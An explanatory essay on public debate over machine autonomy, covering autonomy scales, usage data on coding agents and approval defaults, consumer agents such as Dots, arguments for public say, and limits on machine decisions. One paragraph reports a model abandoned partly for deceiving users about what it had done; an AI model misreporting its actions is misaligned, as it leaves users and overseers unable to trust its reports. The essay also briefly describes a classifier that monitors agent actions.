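# Public debate about how much autonomy to give machines

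## What is machine autonomy, and who sets it today?

The public debate about machine autonomy concerns how much people should let machines do without a person involved, and who gets to decide. Some cars now carry passengers without a driver, some weapons can select targets, software sorts claims for state benefits, and programs that run on large language models write code, answer email and spend money. In each case someone, usually a company, an army, a government office or an individual user, chose how much the machine would do before a person had to step in. These choices also affect people outside those groups, and a central question in the debate is whether they should have a say, and in what form.

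Public debate about machine autonomy can include deliberation as well as argument in newspapers. Deliberation is discussion in which people hear information and opposing reasons before they state a view. It can take place in a mini-public, a group of ordinary people whom organisers pick by lot to resemble the population. Deliberation needs an agreed subject, but engineers, philosophers and advertisers use "autonomy" to mean different things.

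### Automation, autonomy and capability

Automation means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do. Machine autonomy is the extent to which people have set a system up to act without human involvement. A system can be heavily automated without being very autonomous. For example, payroll software may calculate every salary in a company but release no money until a clerk approves the batch.

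Some definitions of machine autonomy include freedom to decide as well as the absence of supervision. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses this wider definition. Its scale runs from agents that do exactly what a person asked for to agents that decide what to do and how to do it, with little or no human involvement.

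An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot that recommends a hotel becomes an agent when it is given a web browser and a card number. Using an agent is a form of delegation, which means giving a person or machine a task and some authority over how to do it. Human oversight is the ability people keep to approve, watch, correct or stop what the machine does. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences for it. A manager who delegates a task to a junior colleague still has to explain the decisions made, and much of the argument about machines is over whether the same is true of someone who delegates to a machine.

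*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that developers can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capability, meaning how well it performs. The two are easy to confuse because they have tended to rise together. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can have a lot if its task is narrow. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from the range of things a system can do. In its example, an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching has high autonomy even though its only tool is a calculator.

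The most consequential confusion is between machine autonomy and the autonomy of persons. When philosophers call a person autonomous, they usually mean that she can form her own purposes, weigh reasons for them and answer for what she does. A machine can run unattended without being able to do any of this. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) argues that talk of autonomous machines leads people to credit them with something comparable to human autonomy. It also describes a "sociotechnical blindness" that hides the people who work at every stage of a system's design and deployment. Johnson and Verdicchio were partly worried that public fear of uncontrollable AI might impede research, and readers may want to discount for that, but the diagnosis holds up without this motive. People who think of autonomy as something a machine grows into, rather than something a person sets,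 will see little to decide.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agent products, uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, "rather than independent volition".

A machine may still not behave as its autonomy setting specifies. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, abandoned a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. An agent built to report back to its user can give false reports. The level of autonomy describes the arrangement between person and machine, and testers have to find out whether the machine works that way in practice.

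### Ten levels, then five roles

Engineers have graded machine autonomy since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, carries it out if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human objects in time. At the highest level, the computer acts on its own and informs the human only if its program requires it. Many later scales are based on this one.

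Feng and colleagues reduced the scale to five levels, defined by what the user does while the agent works. The user can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Suppose, for example, that a traveller wants a long weekend in Lisbon in May for under 900 euros, and her agent has a browser, access to her calendar and email, and her payment card. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level.

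**Operator (level 1).** The traveller plans the trip herself. She decides to look for flights before hotels, opens the airline sites and types in her own card details. The agent compares fares when she clicks a button and may suggest a cheaper airport, but it carries out nothing until she tells it to. Most products with "copilot" in their names work this way. Feng and colleagues think the role suits high-stakes expert work, where a mistake has serious consequences or somebody will have to answer for it, and work the user is trying to learn from.

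**Collaborator (level 2).** She and the agent share the work. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it directly, leaving the flights and airport transfer to the agent and keeping the hotel for herself because she knows the city. They work in parallel, and she can take over a half-finished booking at any point. If a fare site requires a login, the agent tells her and she decides whether the site is worth the trouble. This level requires the most communication, and a good deal depends on how smoothly the interface lets them pass work back and forth.

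**Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads for longer stretches and asks the user about her preferences, such as whether she would leave at six in the morning to save 80 euros, or whether she prefers a central hotel or a quiet one. She can comment, pause the work and ask for part of it to be redone, but she may have no way to take over herself. The difficulty is now timing, because an agent that consults her too late has already built the trip around a flight she would have refused.

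**Approver (level 4).** Before the work starts, the user lists the steps that need her consent, such as logins and payments above 100 euros. The agent shows her its plan for information only. It picks the flight and the hotel, then returns with a finished booking for her to accept or reject. At the consultant level, it would have asked what sort of hotel she wanted before choosing one. Feng and colleagues see a risk of "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level, because users may stop reading what they approve. They also argue that an agent that needs only one easy click to take a risky action is about as risky as one that needs no click. Safety rules based on levels will have to account for this.

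**Observer (level 5).** She sends the request and later finds the tickets in her inbox. The agent booked another hotel when the first was full and moved the dates when the fare rose. She can read a log of what it did and stop everything with an emergency switch, but she cannot steer it. The essay concedes that the risks here may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since a small error compounds over many steps. For example, a wrong flight date carries through to the hotel, the transfer and the calendar. The essay makes exceptions for tasks so complex that a person's intervention makes the result worse, and for closed test environments whose effects cannot reach the outside world.

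Products seldom fit a single level of autonomy. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry rates that OpenAI product at levels 2 to 4. Users can take control and hand it back, which is collaboration (level 2). The agent can also ask for feedback (level 3), but in some cases it continues if none comes (level 4). A user may therefore increase the agent's autonomy by not responding, without changing any setting.

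An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to describe. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks with no human help, then adding help until it passes a chosen threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This test fits poorly with their own definition of autonomy. An agent that passes alone would score level 5 even if its maker had built it to check with the user along the way, unless it halts when nobody replies. The test may therefore reflect a good deal of capability, which they set out to separate from autonomy.

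A second limit, which matters more for public debate, is that the scale describes only the relation between an agent and its user. It leaves out other people the agent affects, such as the hotel clerk who receives its email or the next guest for a room it reserved and then cancelled. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not, by default, disclose that they are AI to the people they deal with.

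### Who chooses the level

Developers first choose how much autonomy a machine has, through what they build and what they switch on by default. Users can then change the settings. Employers and public agencies choose when they buy a system and configure it for their staff. Regulators can set limits on all of them. The best evidence on how developers' and users' choices interact comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of real use of its own models.

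Anthropic used two sets of records. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file or sending a message) that customers' agents made through its public programming interface. This sample was broad, but the company could examine each action only in isolation. The other set came from Claude Code, its agent for writing software, where it could follow whole sessions. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the underlying conversations instead of reading them themselves, and they checked its judgments against internal data where they could.

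By default, Claude Code at the time asked the user to approve each action. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from the start until the agent stops.

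Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from checking every step to letting the agent run and intervening when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. The company notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison is also between people at different stages of use, so some of the gap may reflect who stays with the product. The accounts were created after 19 September 2025, so users who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day, which is not typical use.

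The length of turns offers some evidence on whether capability drives autonomy. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across new model releases, whereas each release should have produced a jump if capability alone were responsible. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The inference is only suggestive, because the product was improving and its user base was growing over the same months, but it fits the argument that capability and autonomy are separate quantities.

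On risk the headline numbers are mild. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Several things qualify them:

- Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the figures for oversight are upper limits.
- The researchers could not tell real financial trades from simulated ones, or see checks that customers applied later.
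- Software engineering made up nearly half the calls, and software is unusually easy to test and undo.
- The study covered one company's models.

Even 0.8% of a sample that size is about 8,000 actions. Because the method assessed actions one by one, it could not show whether a series of reversible steps had an irreversible combined effect. Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex.

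Six months later, on 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans so that they no longer ask for approval of each action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A second program, a classifier, now reviews each action and blocks those it rates as irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. In late October the company began extending the same default to most of its Claude apps. On the five-role scale, the user has moved from consenting to every step to something near the approver's role, with software doing much of the approving.

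The reasons Anthropic gave show how users and developers influence each other. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, which the company took as a sign that many were clicking by reflex, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. About 62% had ever bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks fully bypassed. The company reported that the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than people did in its own tests. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

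So existing users' habits became part of the case for a new default, which now sets the habits of new users. The product has changed since the February finding that beginners approve automatically in a fifth of sessions. Users who had already chosen a different setting kept it, though some saw a prompt inviting them to switch. People who never open the settings page got whatever the company chose. Such a choice affects many people. A separate analysis by Anthropic drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and put average use at 20 hours a week.

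Employers can give machines more or less autonomy than their staff would choose. An administrator can set one mode for a whole organisation or turn off the automatic mode. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a US company, made automatic mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and that the payroll firm Gusto adopted it because repeated permission requests were pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Thirteen of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed are tools for business workflows, so a purchasing decision will often determine how much autonomy a product has before any employee sees it. Much the same is true of public agencies. When a benefits office buys software to assess claims, the contract and the configuration determine whether a caseworker looks at a refusal before it goes out to the claimant, who neither buys nor uses the software.

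Regulators act most directly where the law demands a permit, as it does in many places for driverless cars. Governments decide on military autonomy, individually and in talks with each other, and liability law affects everyone's choices indirectly by settling who pays for harm. Controls on general-purpose agents are looser. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but a program that books trips would not normally count as high-risk. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which a given agent may operate. The developer would have to submit the agent for testing, with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or setting changed. One developer, Anthropic, used its February findings to argue against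 rules requiring humans to approve every action, saying such rules create friction without necessarily adding safety. The argument has evidence behind it, but it comes from a company that sells agents.

Anyone outside the companies who wants to judge such claims has little to go on. Staufer and colleagues found no public safety information for 135 of the 240 entries they tried to fill in. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct the record, and four offered substantive comments. Since then, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) has proposed that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee the agents at work on their own systems, and has given a first set for Anthropic. The company plans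 to have outside evaluators check the figures.

### Agents for everyone

Until recently most of this concerned programmers. In autumn 2026 the largest technology companies began selling agents to the general public. On 29 September OpenAI introduced Dots, a personal agent inside ChatGPT, at first for subscribers to its more expensive Pro plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the start was limited because the feature uses a lot of computing power and because OpenAI and its users needed to learn how people would use it. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company opened Dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December. The expansion reached users worldwide, and the agents are switched on by default for organisations on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people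 in ChatGPT*.

What the agents may do varies by action. Dots can sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords. In the United States, Plus subscribers can also make purchases inside ChatGPT, though Ortiz notes that the user must approve each one. OpenAI gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. The user is an approver in the last step, but the earlier steps fit the five-role scale less well, because that scale starts from a user's request and here the agent found the task. OpenAI advertises as a feature that Dots "find ways to help before you ask". The user approves the refund, but their only occasion to decide whether a machine should go through their purchases at all was when they connected the account.

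Meta, which owns Instagram and WhatsApp, promotes its consumer agent, Muse, as a future equal of those two products. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Muse is free and that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. A company that earns money from completed purchases has a commercial reason to show users few confirmation screens. At the launch of Dots, Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".

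Nearly everyone in this chain acts within their own authority and for understandable reasons. A programmer clicks "don't ask again" because each request looks like the last. A manager buys the product that saves the most time, and a product team changes a default after seeing what users already do. Anthropic describes the autonomy of agents in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", which is accurate but incomplete. Together, such choices determine how much of a society's buying, correspondence, programming and official business goes ahead without a person looking at it. Nobody chose that total, and no company can measure it, because each sees only its own traffic.

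## Why should the public have a say?

The fact that nobody chose how much machines now do unattended is not, by itself, a reason for a public debate. Nobody chose the number of restaurants in a city either, and few people want a public debate about that. Advocates of a debate about machines therefore have to explain what is different about them. They have offered at least five explanations, which support different kinds of public involvement.

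The public's say can be weak or strong. Publicity means that whoever decides tells people what a machine will do and why. Consultation means that they ask people for their views first, without promising to follow them. A public decision is binding, and may come from a referendum, a legislature that answers to voters, or a mini-public to which a legislature has given real power. People who call for "public debate" often don't say which of these they want.

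### Calls for debate since 1960

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put in, and that its owners can therefore correct it at any time. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He added that a machine may work so fast that people understand what it did only after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

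Wiener thought that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really have, and should try hard to imagine where full use of the new techniques will lead. He also thought that scientists who saw dangers had a duty to speak about them openly, but his article contains no proposal that the public decide anything.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, wanted the public to have more say over technology. *Token Ethicists and Non-existent Moral Communities* (2019), a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, quotes his complaint from about three decades earlier that citizens could shape technology "only in the market or other highly privatized settings". In *Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship* (2005), Winner recalls spending the 1980s and 1990s urging Americans to discuss networked computing before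 it remade their institutions. Enthusiasts in Silicon Valley and elsewhere replied that computers were democratic by nature and that the market should be left to work.

In April 2003, the House Science Committee invited him to speak about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at close to the scale of atoms. According to the committee's summary, he said that ignoring public concerns about research had produced distrust and resistance. He recommended that panels of citizens study the issues, and NetFuture, a newsletter he wrote for, called this proposal a crucial part of his testimony. The nanotechnology act that Congress passed later that year provided for citizens' panels and similar events.

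The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems*, published in August 2009, reported on a roundtable that called for public debate. Its members came mostly from engineering, universities, government bodies and companies such as IBM and BAE Systems. Their questions for debate included what people lose by giving up choice, when an autonomous system is good enough, who should certify it and who is responsible when it fails. They wanted ministers to hear from the public before anyone paid for automated highways, but they did not propose changing who makes the decision. Nor did they want public opinion to be the only criterion for funding research, pointing out that people had once objected to railways and heart transplants.

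In 2020 the National Engineering Policy Centre, which the Royal Academy of Engineering leads on behalf of 43 professional bodies, renewed the appeal. In the Academy's press notice *How safe is safe enough?*, an executive of the driverless-vehicle company Oxbotica asks for an open public conversation "to build a culture of trust", a phrase that presupposes the vehicles will be introduced.

The most demanding call for public involvement came from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, fifteen people who advise the European Commission. In its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018), the group asked the Commission to launch a wide public deliberation on the values that should govern these machines. It held that key decisions on regulating AI should result from democratic debate and public engagement. It went further by saying that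 people should develop and use the machines only in ways that serve the global good "as determined by outcomes of deliberative democratic processes". Taken literally, that would give citizens authority over what companies build, though the statement does not describe how they would use it.

### People who never chose the machine

A passenger who orders a driverless taxi accepts some risk in return for a ride, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of it bears part of the risk without getting a ride. A benefit claimant is in a similar position when an agency's software turns down her application. If it is wrong to impose a serious risk on people without asking them, those who release such machines owe a hearing to people like the pedestrian and the claimant.

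The Royal Academy of Engineering noted that people judge a risk more harshly when someone imposes it on them than when they feel they can control it. The Academy was predicting how the public would react, which does not show that anyone is owed a say. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies provides a better basis for that moral claim. It argues that human dignity requires that people be able to intervene and take part in matters that concern them, and it concludes that nobody should manage human beings the way they manage objects or data.

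Consumer choice may be enough when a machine's mistakes fall mostly on the person who switched it on, as with the hotel-booking agent in the previous section. Believers in the market extend the argument to driverless taxis, since anyone who dislikes them can refuse to ride in them, but that refusal does not protect pedestrians. Purchases are also an unreliable record of what people think the rules should be. In the Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a television interview, the bioethicist Wendell Wallach described research on cars that face an unavoidable crash. Most people thought the car should do whatever kills the fewest, but most of the same people would not buy a car that might sacrifice its occupants. Sales figures would reflect what they were willing to buy but not what they thought the car should do.

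The argument is weakest where it moves from being affected by a decision to having a vote on it. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose marriage to a woman, her answer matters enormously to all of them, but none of them gets a vote on it. One can reply that the suitors have no right to the outcome they want, whereas a pedestrian has a right not to be run over. But courts, regulators and compensation schemes already exist to protect such rights. The people in danger may also not be the people who would get to vote. Those most at risk from an autonomous weapon usually live in a different country from the one that deploys it.

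People whom a machine might harm have a good claim to be warned, protected and consulted, in a way that seeks out the particular groups at risk, such as blind pedestrians or benefit claimants with unusual work histories. The risk of harm is a reason to let the public decide mainly where nobody can opt out. Public roads are the clearest case, because a city cannot get consent from everyone who might cross the street.

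### How much risk, and for whose gain

Engineers can estimate how often a machine will fail, but they are not trained to judge how many failures are worth accepting for cheaper transport, or whether a gain to one group justifies a loss to another.

Suppose that in a city, vans with human drivers kill 20 people a year, 16 in vehicles and 4 on bicycles. Driverless vans would kill 10, 2 in vehicles and 8 on bicycles, so switching to them would halve total deaths but double deaths among cyclists. Better data could make these numbers more certain, but data alone can't settle whether the city should switch.

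The 2009 roundtable asked whether autonomous systems must meet higher standards than human operators and, if so, how much higher. It left the question for debate, although the engineers present knew more about failure rates than almost anyone. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies also objected that people usually discuss the ethics of driverless cars through puzzles about whom a car should hit. Such puzzles encourage people to do arithmetic and overlook earlier questions, such as which design choices led to the emergency and who gets to weigh one value against another.

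Experts know more than the public, which is the obvious objection to giving the public a say. Wiener complained in 1960 that people had based their attitude to machines on an imperfect understanding of how they work. The EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement by the European Union to a United Nations meeting, warned that the political debate on AI was running ahead of the empirical one, with governments acting on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. The public would answer the cyclists' question badly if it relied on wrong figures.

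Experts should give the public good figures on how often machines fail. But an expert who also recommends an acceptable failure rate is making a judgement about whose losses matter, and an engineering degree gives that judgement no extra weight.

In practice, the division between public values and expert facts is less tidy. Someone who says "no machine should be allowed to do that" may be stating a value or may overestimate how often the machine fails. Experts' values also affect which harms they count. The Academy cites people's eventual acceptance of trains and transplants to show that public objections can be mistaken. These examples are weaker evidence than intended because they include only technologies that went ahead, leaving out any projects that objectors rightly stopped.

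Showing that a question is not technical also does not show that the public should answer it, because judges and ministers settle questions of value every day. The argument needs a further premise, which most democrats accept, that no citizen's view on matters of value counts for more than another's. With that premise, the argument strongly supports a public decision, but only on broad limits, such as how much risk is acceptable or how to distribute it fairly, and not on details such as braking software.

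### Rules and the people bound by them

A long tradition in political philosophy holds that people are obliged to obey a rule only if they had some part in making it, or could at least have agreed to it. Jürgen Habermas gave the modern version in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), where he argued that valid norms are those that everyone they might affect could agree to in a reasoned discussion. The European ethics group similarly treats democracy as the means by which people exercise a right to self-determination.

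In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene says that people do not mind machines making decisions, but "we want to have decided that they are the ones making those decisions". The operator of a walking robot, for example, is content to let it choose where each foot lands, within limits. An employer who tells someone to go and solve a problem relies on unstated assumptions, such as that the employee will not break the law or spend all the company's money. But with a machine that can act in open-ended ways, Greene thinks it is hard to hand over one thing without handing over everything.

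Greene's "we" could mean the user, in which case a settings page may be enough, or it could mean everyone who lives under the decision. In the second sense, hardly anyone has decided anything, and many do not know there was a decision to make. Balaram's *The ethics of ceding more power to machines* reports 2018 figures from a British survey by the RSA, a social policy charity, and the polling firm YouGov. Only 32% of people knew that organisations were using AI to make decisions at all, and 9% knew of automated decision systems in criminal justice. Awareness has presumably risen since then. Still, people cannot have agreed to an arrangement they have never heard of, so on Greene's account they should at least be told about it.

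Many advocates make the more practical argument that participation leads people to accept the machines. Balaram warns that people who feel technology is beyond their control may resist it and lose its benefits. Winfield and Jirotka (2018) include public engagement in their plan for governing robots and AI, and treat ethical governance as essential to public trust. Participation may well increase acceptance, but that is a poor basis for a right to take part. If an advertising campaign produced the same acceptance, this reason for consulting the public would disappear. People have also accepted many machines without being consulted. Lifts once had human operators, and passengers got used to riding without them because the lifts worked.

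Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, rejects the moral version. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that voters are mostly ignorant of politics and have little reason to learn more, since one vote almost never changes a result. He compares them to a jury that convicts without paying attention to the evidence. In his view, citizens have a right not to live under incompetent political decisions, much as defendants have a right to competent jurors. Having a small part in making a bad rule is little comfort to the person it harms. Brennan is willing to try systems that give more power to people who know more.

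This objection is serious, and it should be strongest on technical subjects like machine autonomy, but two things weaken it here. First, political knowledge is unevenly spread, and a test of it would tend to favour richer and better-educated people. The benefits claimants who know most about what a faulty system does to a household might well fail. Second, one scheme Brennan discusses, from the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, picks voters by lottery and has them study the issues before they vote, which is close to a mini-public. Brennan doubts that deliberation generally improves people's judgement, and a later section looks at the evidence.

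*Against Deliberation* (1997), by the political scientist Lynn Sanders, argues that deliberation rewards people who speak calmly, speak in general terms and sound reasonable, and that listeners more readily hear those qualities in people who already have status. Sanders drew on research into American juries, where members were formally equal but men and people with better jobs tended to talk more and were more likely to lead the group. She preferred testimony, in which people tell their own story in their own way without having to present it as a contribution to the common good.

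Organisers can partly address this by choosing participants by lot, using trained facilitators, and hearing from a man who lost his benefits to a software error without requiring him to propose a policy. But they cannot ensure that the other participants give his words due weight. Sanders's objection is therefore a stronger argument against giving a deliberative panel the final decision than against public decisions in general, since a ballot counts every vote equally, however well the voter speaks.

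Of the five arguments, this one most directly supports a public decision. Many who hold it would be satisfied with a vote in an elected parliament, provided that the parliament actually decides. The argument does not require a mini-public or a referendum.

### Early enough to make a difference

The standard form of the argument from timing is Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought these two conditions were seldom met at the same time. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it, and by the time the harm is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

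His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then the car was so closely tied to other technologies that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct instead of relying on better forecasting. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, it should do little damage in the meantime, and they should be able to undo it cheaply. But Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, points out that correctability costs money, because somebody has to pay for monitoring and for keeping alternatives open. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the price of monitoring it or compared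 a more correctable car with a less correctable one. Some mistakes are also trivial, and some goals are urgent enough to justify a less flexible choice.

Croy responds to the dilemma by pointing out that knowledge comes in degrees. The consequences of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to predict than those of the first cars. Where people know little, Croy argues, they should pursue several designs at once and make sure that some are easy to reverse. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma a warning about a common pattern rather than a law that always holds.

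AI agents only partly fit the pattern. A company can reverse a default setting in an afternoon, so the software itself does well on Collingridge's test. The changes that people and organisations make around it are harder to reverse. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot restore the old arrangement by changing a setting, and people who have stopped reading what they approve do not easily start again. The moment for debate can also pass unnoticed. In 2009 the Royal Academy of Engineering observed that technologies for monitoring old and ill people at home had "crept up on us", with hardly any discussion of whether they were acceptable.

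One objection to giving the public a say is that people die when useful technology is delayed. In the same interview, Wallach told the Carnegie Council that one American study found human error was a factor in as many as 93% of road accidents. He argued that thousands of people may die needlessly if fear of an extremely rare dilemma keeps millions from buying driverless cars. The Academy said that people compare autonomous systems with perfection when they should compare them with what the systems replace. According to Experientia's blog post *Are we ready for the Autonomous Age?*, a *New Scientist* journalist wondered when the Academy's report came out whether the debate was needed or would only hold up useful technology.

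The strength of the objection depends on whether the machine is safer than the people it replaces, and a later section covers the crash figures. If it is safer, a year's delay has victims, even if nobody can name them, and advocates of debate ought to count them. But machines can be used while the debate continues, because regulators can allow trials that expire after a fixed term. By 2020 the American company Nuro had a fixed-term exemption that let its delivery vans run on public roads without controls for a driver. Such a trial lets a city collect evidence, and saves lives if the machine is safer, and someone has to decide again when the term ends. Skipping the debate can also cause delay, if Winner was right that ignoring people makes them resist.

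The weakest part of this argument is the step from when to decide to who should decide. Collingridge's dilemma is only about timing, and it gives no reason for citizens to be the ones deciding. If experts cannot foresee a technology's effects, a randomly chosen panel will not foresee them either. The dilemma does support early publicity, monitoring with public results, and consulting people about which effects to look out for. An early public decision makes most sense when it sets the conditions for turning back, such as how long a permit lasts and what evidence would end it.

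### Who holds the power

The last argument is that if machines act for their owners, each task people hand to them also moves some control to those owners. The futurist Paul Saffo wrote in the Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, a 2023 collection of expert opinion, that however clever AI systems become, "they will always work for someone", and that this someone will not be the user. In the same collection, the technology researcher danah boyd asked readers to look beyond the tools and consider who has power over whom. A few companies own most of the machines, and in 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies had observed that advanced AI was accumulating largely in private hands and that much of it was proprietary.

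Winner argued that the public should have a say because companies that promote a technology have an obvious conflict of interest, and elected officials too often depend on private interests to be trusted with the matter alone. His example was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which relaxed American rules on who could own communications businesses. Supporters promised cheap broadband and more freedom, but by Winner's account the result was that a handful of companies came to own much of the country's press, radio and television. Winner opposed the act, and other causes were also at work in the media business, so his account is only one interpretation.

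While European governments were negotiating the AI Act, CAIML's *A public statement on the EU AI Act* warned against leaving safeguards for powerful models to a few large companies, arguing that self-regulation had already failed with social media. The Act passed in 2024, but the Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) argues that the law's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments risks moving regulatory power back to private actors. A parliament can vote for human oversight but let others decide what counts as oversight. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* argues that choices about the autonomy of agents are "being made by default" and should not belong to AI companies alone.

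Marcus Foth, another contributor to the Pew Research Center's collection, thought it would be "absolutely a good thing" if the humans now in charge were no longer making the decisions in 2035, given the state of the planet. Saffo's point is the natural reply, since moving a decision from one powerful group to a machine usually gives control of it to whoever runs the machine.

Private ownership is only part of the problem. Public bodies such as armies and benefits offices can also use machines to act on people who have no way to challenge them, so moving decisions from a company to a ministry may only change who holds the power. There are also other checks, such as competition law, compulsory disclosure and independent audits, and some of them may restrain a large company better than public debate would.

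Still, this argument is the least compatible with consultation alone. A company that asks for people's views but remains free to ignore them has as much power as before, and perhaps more goodwill. Balaram's citizens' jury ran in partnership with the AI company DeepMind, and the Collective Intelligence Project contributes to a forum that Stanford University convened alongside Meta, PayPal and others. Anyone worried about concentrated power should want to know, before the discussion starts, whether the sponsor has agreed to be bound by the result.

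## Are there decisions that machines should never make alone?

The firmest limit the public could set is a list of tasks that no machine may do alone, however good it becomes. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. He came to this view partly through his 1966 program ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning what users typed into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat patients.

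Weizenbaum objected to two kinds of computer application. He called it obscene to substitute a computer for a person in work that depends on respect, understanding and love. He also warned against applications that would clearly have irreversible and not fully predictable side effects. One of his examples was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it easier to monitor conversations. It has made monitoring easier, but it has also let people who cannot type dictate letters, so it is still hard to say whether he was right.

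John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book with some irritation. He thought that a computer psychotherapist would be perfectly moral if it cured people, and that vague moralising about science invites authoritarian abuse. To answer him, anyone who wants to keep a task from machines permanently must still explain why delegating it would be wrong even if the machine did it well.

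### Four tests

A machine decides alone when its decision takes effect without a person judging that case. Advocates of limits have proposed several tests for when to forbid this, and the tests lead to different conclusions for killing in war, sentencing criminals and caring for the sick.

The most obvious test is whether a decision can cause irreversible harm. Killing meets this test, and a prison sentence partly does, since an appeal court can free a prisoner but cannot give back the years. The test gives odd results in medicine. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm, without anyone's approval, because the patient could die during the wait. Acting and waiting can both do permanent harm here, and the device is used because it is faster than any doctor. Irreversibility is a good reason to demand strong evidence before using a machine, and to involve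 a person when there is time, but it does not justify a general ban.

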